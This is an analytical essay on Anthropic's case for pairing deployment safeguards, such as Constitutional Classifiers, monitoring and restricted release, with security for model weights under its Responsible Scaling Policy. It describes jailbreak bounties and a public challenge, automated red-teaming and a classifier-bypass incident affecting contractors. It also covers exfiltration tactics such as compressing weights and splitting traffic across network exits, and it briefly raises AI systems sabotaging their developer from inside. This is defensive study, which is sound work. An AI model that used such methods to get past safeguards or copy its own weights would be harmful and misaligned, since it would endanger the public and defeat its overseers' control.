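# Anthropic's case for pairing deployment safeguards with model weight security

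## The argument that misuse has two routes

Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude language models, has argued since 2023 that preventing catastrophic misuse of a powerful model requires both safeguards on the product that customers use and security that keeps thieves from taking the model itself. The company built this pairing into its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. In the policy's first version, Anthropic (2023) described catastrophic harm as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without an AI model. In May 2025 the company applied a heightened form of both defences for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

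### Weights, safeguards and jailbreaks

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training sets these numbers, and a suitable computer with a copy of them can turn a prompt into an answer. Claude's customers never receive the file. They type into an app, or their software sends requests over an API (an interface for calling the model remotely). Anthropic or a cloud partner runs the model on machines it controls and sends back only the output.

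This arrangement lets the company apply deployment safeguards. Developers build one into the weights by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The others operate outside the weights. Separate classifiers screen prompts and answers, monitoring software searches for abuse after the fact, and staff can close accounts or decide who gets wider access. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these measures. Jailbreaks vary in severity, as Anthropic noted in a 2026 proposal for grading them, and some unblock only minor misbehaviour. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many harmful requests.

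A person who has copied the weights does not need a jailbreak. The classifiers, monitoring and account bans all run on the developer's systems, so they do not apply to the copy. The copy keeps the model's trained refusals, but a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. In 2023 Anthropic judged that this would almost certainly cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The company therefore decided to classify models by their underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not safety training made them refuse.

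### The argument in four premises

The reasoning is spread over several of Anthropic's documents. Reduced to its steps, it runs as follows.

1. A capable enough model could greatly help someone cause a catastrophe.
2. To get that help, an attacker needs long, repeated and unguarded use of the model.
3. An attacker can get such use by defeating the product's safeguards or by stealing the weights.
4. A defence that closes one of these routes leaves the other open.

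It follows that a developer needs both defences.

The evidence that a model could help so much comes mostly from biology. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries—And Triggers a New AI Safety Level* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 produced plans 2.53 times as good as those of people with only the internet. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that someone could try to make a pathogen like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. But a better plan is still far from a weapon, and Anthropic concedes in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that AI help of this kind is "not yet empirically established" and that nobody can confidently quantify the risk.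 The evidence supports a possibility serious enough to guard against, and the rest of the argument is subject to the same uncertainty.

The claim about long use rests on expert opinion. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists, including people at Deloitte and SecureBio, and summarised the result in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied Claude Opus 4. Making such weapons takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more bottleneck steps. Most of a model's help would therefore be guidance over a long period, which the report puts at dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. For the same reason, Anthropic does not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

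A few answers may be enough, though. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might extract a good plan in a short session and then carry it out for months without the model. The company has no confident view on how likely this is, leaves such cases out of its main analysis for now, and admits that its protection against them is weaker. It leaves them out on the grounds that someone working for months would gain far more from continuing advice. That is plausible, but it shows only that long use helps an attacker more, not that an attacker needs it. If a few answers are enough, the case for two defences survives, since a jailbreak and a stolen copy can each supply them. The safeguards would be less effective, however, because a jailbreak that worked for one afternoon would be sufficient and a patch the following week would come too late.

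The claim that jailbreaks and theft are the only routes to misuse is harder to defend. The safeguards report lists seven ways an attacker could get dangerous help. Three use a jailbreak, which the attacker finds in public, discovers alone or buys. Two use stolen weights, either kept private or released widely. The other two fit neither category. An attacker might exploit the exemption that lets vetted customers work without the classifiers, for instance by stealing such a customer's API key, or piece together dangerous help from the answers to questions that look harmless.

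An employee who copies the weights is a thief, but one who misuses internal access has neither stolen nor jailbroken anything. Contractors can be in a similar position. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 to April 2026. A contractor with bad intentions would have had one fewer layer to defeat.

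The two routes are better divided by who controls the machines that run the model. For any given set of weights, that is either the developer (with its partners) or somebody else. On this division, exempt customers, contractors and misbehaving staff fall into the same group as jailbreakers, and the safeguards have to cover every means of access to the model, including those the public never sees. RSP v1.0 already leaned toward this view, since it included misuse by internal users among the risks of deployment.

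Deployment safeguards and weight security still leave two gaps. One is distillation, the training of another model on a stronger model's outputs, which copies capability without touching the weights. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists it with biological misuse among the activities the company had disrupted. The other is an open-weights model of similar ability from a different developer, which an attacker can download and which Anthropic's defences don't cover. In 2023 Anthropic declined to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, because doing so would invite a "race to the bottom". That position concerns the company's own obligations, and guarding Claude still achieves less once an equally capable model is freely available.

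The last premise, that neither defence can replace the other, is well supported. As Anthropic explains, a thief could run the model on outside infrastructure and so gain the persistent, unmonitored access that the company fears. A footnote to the deployment rules adds that passing the required misuse tests might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with public weights, because fine-tuning can probably strip out safeguards easily. Weight security, in turn, clearly does not stop users from jailbreaking a deployed model while its weights stay safely in the data centre. Theft is also harder to undo, because Anthropic can patch its classifiers against a known jailbreak but cannot patch a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

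### An example with invented numbers

How much each defence is worth depends on the state of the other. Suppose that in a given year there is a 30% chance that someone finds a jailbreak good enough for the purpose, and a 5% chance that someone steals the weights. Both figures are invented. Call them a and b. If the routes open independently, both stay closed with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so the chance that at least one opens is

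1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.335, or 33.5%.

| Invented case | Jailbreak (a) | Theft (b) | At least one route opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 5% | 33.5% |
| Theft risk halved | 30% | 2.5% | 31.75% |
| Theft impossible | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Jailbreak risk halved | 15% | 5% | 19.25% |
| Jailbreak risk cut to 2% | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |

Perfect security lowers the total risk by 3.5 percentage points here, while merely halving the jailbreak risk lowers it by more than 14. This is because the total equals a + b − ab, so each point off b lowers it by 1 − a, or 0.70 of a point, and no amount of security can bring it below a. In the bottom row, perfect security would remove another 4.9 points, and perfect safeguards only 1.9. A developer that keeps working on the smaller risk soon gains little, so the argument for having both defences does not imply spending equally on them.

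The total depends little on whether the two events are independent. With a at 30% and b at 5%, it must lie between 30% and 35% however they are related. Attackers who switch routes are a bigger problem. If better safeguards push a determined group towards theft, b rises as a falls, and the safeguards reduce the total by less than the table suggests.

The formula also treats every opening as equally bad, and correcting this can change the answer. A public jailbreak is available to anyone who searches for it. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 200 people would try to use one, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, while a stolen copy of the model would serve a single group with a 1 in 50 chance. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.30 × 200 ÷ 2,000 = 0.03 from the jailbreak and 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001 from the theft, one-thirtieth as many. Anthropic likewise ranks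 publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks as the most important threat and considers theft unlikely.

Duration and copying increase the risk from theft relative to jailbreaks. Anthropic expects such jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. If the harm falls in proportion, availability on one day in ten reduces the 0.03 to 0.003. Stolen weights do not expire, and they can spread beyond the group that stole them. The weights of Meta's original Llama model, for example, leaked in March 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. If the thieves in the example posted their copy, the same 200 people could use it, and the figure for theft would rise to 0.05 × 200 ÷ 2,000 = 0.005, which exceeds the figure for the patched jailbreak. The copy would also still be available the year after. Anthropic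 thinks theft followed by wide release is unlikely, partly because it expects to notice and shut the model down. This may work against a website that hosts the model, but it is much less convincing for a file that strangers can pass to one another.

### From a security post to ASL-3

The pairing began as little more than a phrase in Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 25, 2023), which called for protecting advanced models from "theft or misuse" at levels far above ordinary commercial practice. Its remedies were mainly about security. The chief one was two-party control, under which no employee has standing access to critical systems and anyone who needs access must ask a colleague to grant it for a limited time. The company also suggested that governments might eventually make such measures compulsory. The next day, it published a separate post on misuse, *Frontier threats red teaming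 for AI safety* (2023), about red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

RSP v1.0 brought the two subjects together that September. It distinguished "deployment risks", which arise from active use of a model, from "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing one. Each AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale loosely modelled on US biosafety levels, came with measures for both. Containment measures for ASL-3 had to be ready before the company trained such a model, because a model is worth stealing even before any customer has used it. Deployment measures had to be ready only before the company put the model to use.

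Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) reorganised the scheme so that each safety level consists of a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. A model's measured capabilities determine which standards it must meet. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons needs both at ASL-3. A model that could automate AI research needs, at minimum, only the Security Standard. The company therefore requires the pairing for misuse, but not for every danger. It also published plans for both sets of protections with the new version, including decoy weights to catch intruders.

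The standards that governed Claude Opus 4 stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025. To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, the company must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. It has to do seven things:

- map the ways an adversary could misuse the system;
- build several layers of defence;
- show through red teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to extract seriously useful help with any consistency;
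- repair breaches promptly;
- decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable;
- set rules for trusted users;
- hold partners' systems to the same criteria.

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires that the company be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", which leaves out the most capable attackers. Its criteria are a threat model, established security practices (with roughly 5–10% of employees working on security), audits that include independent expert red-teamers, and, as in the Deployment Standard, coverage of partners. Only the Deployment Standard has a separate criterion for fixing breaches quickly, which makes sense because a company can patch a jailbreak but can't undo the theft of model weights.

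Anthropic activated both standards before it knew whether it had to. The preceding model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the CBRN threshold for the baseline protections, but it had improved on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to launch its next top model under ASL-3 regardless, so that it would be ready in time and could start finding faults in its protections. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some CBRN tests, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company said it had still not determined that the model needed the higher standard and might later relax the measures. Anthropic later explained that it put biology first because of the potential consequences.

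Anthropic calls this decision "precautionary", which is a fair description of the early planning. By the time of release, however, Anthropic had little choice, because Version 2.2 of the policy requires it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below that threshold.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticises the company over a different promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, yet it released Claude Opus 4 without a public definition while stating that the model did not need ASL-4 protection. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. The complaint is partly right. Version 2.2 describes the next CBRN threshold, substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme,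 but postpones the details of the ASL-4 standards to a future update. Outsiders could therefore see which danger Anthropic claimed to have ruled out, but not what it would have done if it had been unable to rule that danger out.

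## Safeguards on the deployed model

Refusal training alone stops few determined jailbreakers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied a research paper, Anthropic describes generating 10,000 attack prompts and testing them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which blocked only 14% by itself. Anthropic left Claude unchanged and added other models that monitor the conversation. These Constitutional Classifiers are central to the company's defence against chemical and biological misuse.

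### How the classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how to get from written rules to a working filter.

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is allowed. Without the second kind of rule, the filter would refuse too many innocent questions.
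2. A language model that has had no training in refusal writes questions across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks, and contractors supply ordinary harmless questions.
4. The team fine-tunes two classifiers on the results. One screens the user's prompt, and the other screens Claude's answer while Claude is still writing it.
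5. When somebody finds a jailbreak, the team revises the rules or the examples, generates fresh data and trains the classifiers again. Nobody has to collect examples by hand, and Claude itself does not change.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Training minimises the quantity

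λ·L_NTP + Σ L_BCE.

The sum penalises the classifier at every token for the gap between its estimate and the correct label for the full answer. The first term, weighted by λ, continues to train the classifier to predict text. Because a cut-off is final, the highest estimate so far determines whether an answer is stopped. Training therefore shifts gradually from scoring the current estimate to scoring that maximum.

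The choice of threshold is a compromise, since a lower one catches more attacks and also blocks more legitimate users.

### The bounty and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively participated over two months. The researchers put the total effort at more than 3,000 hours, with a central estimate of 4,720. Participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got all ten answered with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

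None of the 113 reports achieved this. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required full detail, the best participant answered only six of the ten questions across all their reports.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which no commercial product could sustain, so the team built a more practical version aimed at chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of the generated attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the bounty hunters had never attacked this version, so the paper's best evidence from human testing and its best practical figures come from different systems.

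As an illustration only, Sharma and colleagues related the scores to real danger by modeling a weapons project as a chain of N steps. At each step the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, in line with the best participant's six out of ten, and otherwise gets partial information. If every step requires a detailed answer, which is a stricter assumption than theirs, the chance of completing the chain is 0.6 to the power N, or 0.6% for ten steps and about 1 in 27,000 for twenty. These figures fall quickly because the model treats the steps as independent. A real attacker can retry a failed question, and a trick that works on one step may well work on the next, so the model probably overstates how well the safeguards work.

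The paper covers only the deployment half of Anthropic's position. Sharma and colleagues recommend monitoring and rapid repair of jailbreaks as additional defences, but do not discuss weight theft in the body of the paper. Their classifiers would not protect against it, since a thief would run the stolen model without them. The researchers do consider removing dangerous knowledge from the model itself, a change that would remain in a stolen copy. They object that "unlearning" often leaves some of the knowledge in place and that filtering the training data is too inflexible.

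Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. In roughly 3,700 hours, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with it. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

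Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weakness. Both points are fair, but the result still showed that a few days of public effort could produce a universal jailbreak.

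Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the target itself because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. The objection matters most when an attacker is stuck on a single step. Anthropic's later scale for grading jailbreaks partly addresses it, at least for cyberattacks, because a narrow jailbreak can still receive a serious rating. SecurityBrief UK reports that the rating is the sum of four scores: how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond public tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it.

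### Cheaper classifiers and automated attackers

The original design judged prompts and answers separately, and further testing found attacks that exploited this separation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced that design with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the prompt that produced it. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front, which checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the stronger one. Many false alarms are tolerable at the first stage because a flag there only triggers a second check.

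The table compares the designs. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Rate per million queries | Running cost (exchange classifier = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | about 0.67 |
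| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | about 0.19 |

The exchange classifier halved the rate, but the counts are small. If it were only as strong as the old design, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to it about a quarter of the time. The time testers needed is further evidence for the improvement. They found four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the old design, after 27 hours on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

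The final system uses a linear probe for the first check, which adds almost no computation because the probe reuses activations, the internal values already calculated while Claude writes. The probe converts a weighted sum of these activations into a probability of harm, σ(w·ψ + b), where ψ stands for the activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that the complete system needs one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

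Even successful jailbreaks can damage the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack on the older design and to 49% under another. Someone running a stolen copy would avoid this loss. The researchers find the losses only somewhat reassuring, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage.

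Governments have tested the classifiers too. Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) direct access to classifier scores, so testers could see how close each attempt came. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI has found some way around every system it has examined, from any developer, although its testers now need longer to find universal jailbreaks.

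The time it takes to get past a safeguard is less reassuring when software can do the searching. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it had built an automated red-teaming system. It compared the system with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of production classifiers, or 24 comparisons in total. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

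Anthropic can use this tool to attack a new classifier for two days and then train on whatever it finds. Outsiders could build a similar tool, but they would lack some of Anthropic's advantages, such as a grader that confirms success, and they would have to send their queries through accounts that Anthropic can ban. Human testers of the two-stage system made about 114,000 queries for each high-risk vulnerability they found, and an attacker who needed close to that many would have trouble staying unnoticed. Anthropic has not yet explained how its tool works or how much dangerous detail it extracted, so outsiders cannot tell how much these obstacles would slow an attacker with a similar one.

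Some evidence already suggests that the bounties understate the threat. The bounty hunters found no attack that got the two-stage system to answer every question in nearly full detail. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. Surviving a given number of hours of human attack is therefore weaker evidence of a system's robustness than it was in 2025.

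If attackers find jailbreaks faster, Anthropic also has to repair them faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need 63 days to find a new universal jailbreak after each repair, and that Anthropic then needs seven days to close it. A jailbreak is available for seven days in every 70, or one day in ten. If automation cuts the search to seven days and repairs still take seven, a jailbreak is available half the time. To get back to one day in ten, Anthropic would have to repair each jailbreak within about 19 hours. It would also have to know about each jailbreak, which is hard when an attacker keeps the method secret.

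*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* criticizes how AI developers handle jailbreak reports from outsiders. It draws on Adam Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Gleave and his co-authors write that the companies listen, but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee to act. They do credit Anthropic and OpenAI as the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

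### Conversations that bypassed the classifiers

In the most serious known failure of these safeguards, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed the failure, which did not involve a jailbreak. According to The Next Web, a software flag meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to the model without the classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to build a known chemical or biological weapon.

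Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence that the gap did no harm, but its strength depends on how well one model could pick out dangerous conversations among 133 million exchanges.

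The failure also weakens the design's assumption that its layers fail independently. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a hole in one slice matters little as long as the next slice covers it. Here a single setting removed both the classifier and the record that would have shown it was missing. Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers underestimates the risk when one mistake can disable several of them.

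Anthropic concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely to exist. It also revised its February assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi accepts "low" as reasonable for now. He notes that AISI appears to be much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks, and doubts that even AISI is near the limit of what attackers could achieve. He adds that anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers would probably have just gone around them.

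### Deciding who gets access

Some legitimate work needs answers that the classifiers block. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, which suggests that many of these refusals affect scientists. Anthropic exempts vetted users, so it can keep the classifiers strict without shutting out all researchers.

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld a model from general release: Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* presents the restricted release as a head start for defenders, with partners that include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations got access, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some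 in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) quotes the company's warning that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely.

Unlike a classifier, restricted release does not depend on software recognising a harmful request. It reduces the number of people who can attempt a jailbreak, but it also denies most legitimate users access. As a compromise, Anthropic next released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic describes the cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

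Restricting a model to trusted partners works only if the credentials are secure. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about a problem on its contractor platforms. The Next Web reports that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, without the biological classifiers that block answers. The contractors did not take any weights, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks before the outsider's tip.

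### Monitoring, bans and detected misuse

Real-time classifiers must decide quickly. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline, which search stored conversations for attempted and successful jailbreaks. Under zero data retention, which some business customers want for privacy, the provider does not keep prompts and answers after serving them. A real-time classifier can still block a dangerous answer, but the offline classifiers have nothing to search. The investigation of the contractor gap, for example, was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed.

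Anthropic finished an internal report in March 2026 on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. In May it said it had begun a major project on retention for certain future models, but chose not to set a public deadline for it. It has set a public deadline of January 1, 2027 for automating investigations of misuse across many users and conversations, starting with cyberattacks.

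The usual response when monitoring finds a violation is a ban. Anthropic closed 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), but that number covers violations of every kind, so it provides almost no information about catastrophic misuse. The company's September 2026 threat report is more informative. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station, unnamed actors tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and one request sought help in making a virus more harmful. Anthropic blocked such work. The attempts show that some people do seek this kind of help, but not how many others went unnoticed.

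Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found no malicious use of the Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. The other cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says its older models had looser biological safeguards, aimed mainly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, because tests had shown that those models could not meaningfully help experts. Its current models can help with more complex research, so safeguards designed for novices are no longer enough.

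The report's cases of conventional weapons development show most clearly how safeguards perform against persistent users. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude.

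## Weight security and the thieves it is meant to stop

Banning an account does not stop someone who has already stolen a copy of the model. The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to prevent that theft. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls to meet the standard by May 2025, and it described four of them in some detail.

### How the controls work

An outside thief has to get into Anthropic's systems, gain enough access to reach the weights, and copy them out. The thief might get in through an employee's laptop, a software supplier, an office or a cloud server. Anthropic's devices therefore run only approved programs, a practice called allowlisting, alongside software that monitors for intrusions. The company says this blocks less sophisticated malware.

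A thief could also gain access to the weights by changing a few lines of the security software. In the most sensitive code repositories, Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change and a designated team for the critical parts.

Two-party control, which Anthropic had already recommended in 2023, prevents an intruder from reaching the model weights with just one stolen employee account. Anyone who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a colleague's temporary approval. Two colluding colleagues could still gain access.

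The fourth control limits egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the secure systems. Because the weights are a large file, the limit makes them slow to copy and gives the defenders more time to notice a theft. A file of S bytes takes 8S/r seconds to copy at r bits per second. Anthropic's report gives neither the size of Claude's weights nor the bandwidth limit, so the figures below are invented. They assume a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes, and a 10% chance per day that the defenders notice the copying.

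| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 TB | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Time to copy 0.5 TB | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | over 99% | 7 minutes | over 99% |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 82% | 11 hours | 95% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 14% | 4.6 days | 61% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | under 1% | 46 days | under 1% |

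A thief can compress the model by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, which loses some quality but leaves only a quarter as much data to move. If outgoing data is limited to 10 megabits per second, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 14% to 61%. The limit must also apply to the total across all network exits, or the thief can split the file among them.

Machines that only serve text could conceivably operate under very low limits on outbound bandwidth. A service that produced a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would need 32 megabits per second. Research systems that regularly move large files are harder to restrict. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped to lower them until even a thief who had broken through most other defences would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected.

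Outsiders have less evidence about these controls than about the classifiers. Anthropic mentions audits, simulated attacks and several security certifications, but the report gives no figures comparable to the hours and attack counts published for the jailbreak tests. Anthropic also acknowledges that staff still had exceptions and bypasses to remove. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help a thief, but it leaves the public to take much of the security case on trust.

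### Which attackers the standard covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divides potential thieves into groups. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days |
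| Corporate espionage teams | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have or can request access to systems that process the weights |
| "Basic" insiders, who have no such access | Insiders whom a state has compromised |
| State hackers using broad, untargeted techniques | |

The policy doesn't require protection against the strongest state attackers, on the grounds that the model should not add much to the harm they can already do. The danger that triggers the standard is help for people with only basic technical training, which a government with its own weapons scientists doesn't need.

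Version 2.2, which took effect about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, added the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Despite its label, the new category depends on access rather than skill, so it includes an ordinary engineer who can request time on the right machines.

Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore add little to the risk. The company regards deployment safeguards as the more important defence against this threat, which is consistent with its ranking of public jailbreaks as the leading danger.

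The argument is weaker as a reason for excluding insiders. A single employee who published the weights would give many people a model without safeguards, so the small number of possible thieves is reassuring only if they are unlikely to share what they take. Anthropic thinks that theft followed by wide release is unlikely, but this is a separate judgement, and the case for excluding insiders depends on it.

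The policy's other reason for requiring ASL-3 security is that a model could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic says the threat from such a model generally doesn't depend on theft, because the worry is that AI systems would sabotage the company from inside. That explains why theft by employees matters less, but it also makes a standard about theft an odd main requirement. The policy partly makes up for this by also requiring a written case that the company has dealt with the risks from a model pursuing its own goals.

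Excluding insiders may also weaken protection against outsiders. One LessWrong commenter discussing the policy pointed out that criminal groups typically hack an insider and use that person's access. Two-party control is meant to address this, and if it works, Anthropic can defend against stolen accounts without promising to stop every dishonest engineer.

### The dispute over cloud providers

That discussion followed a November 2025 post in which Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. The company promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and he saw no exception for teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centers run Claude. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the team could reach the machines in person and alter the access logs. Habryka believed a competent team could then extract the weights without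 much difficulty. He cited Anthropic's own paper on secure data centers, which recommends protections that were not yet standard practice.

Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He gave about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. His main concern was whether the policy's promises meant anything.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud. He later added that the May change on sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He took "insiders" to include people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that any of those companies had a team for stealing from its partners. His own concern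 at this level of capability was individual terrorists and small groups.

Habryka objected that the policy's list of attackers refers to "internal employees", which few readers would take to include Google's staff. He also pointed out that if Karnofsky's definition exempts only people with authorised access, it does not exempt most data center managers and executives, so Anthropic must be able to stop them. Karnofsky guessed that they would find extraction quite difficult, but said he was not personally confident. He also could not explain why the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights" when he was thinking of access to the weights themselves.

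Another commenter supported Anthropic's side by citing Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its own staff can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such hardware.

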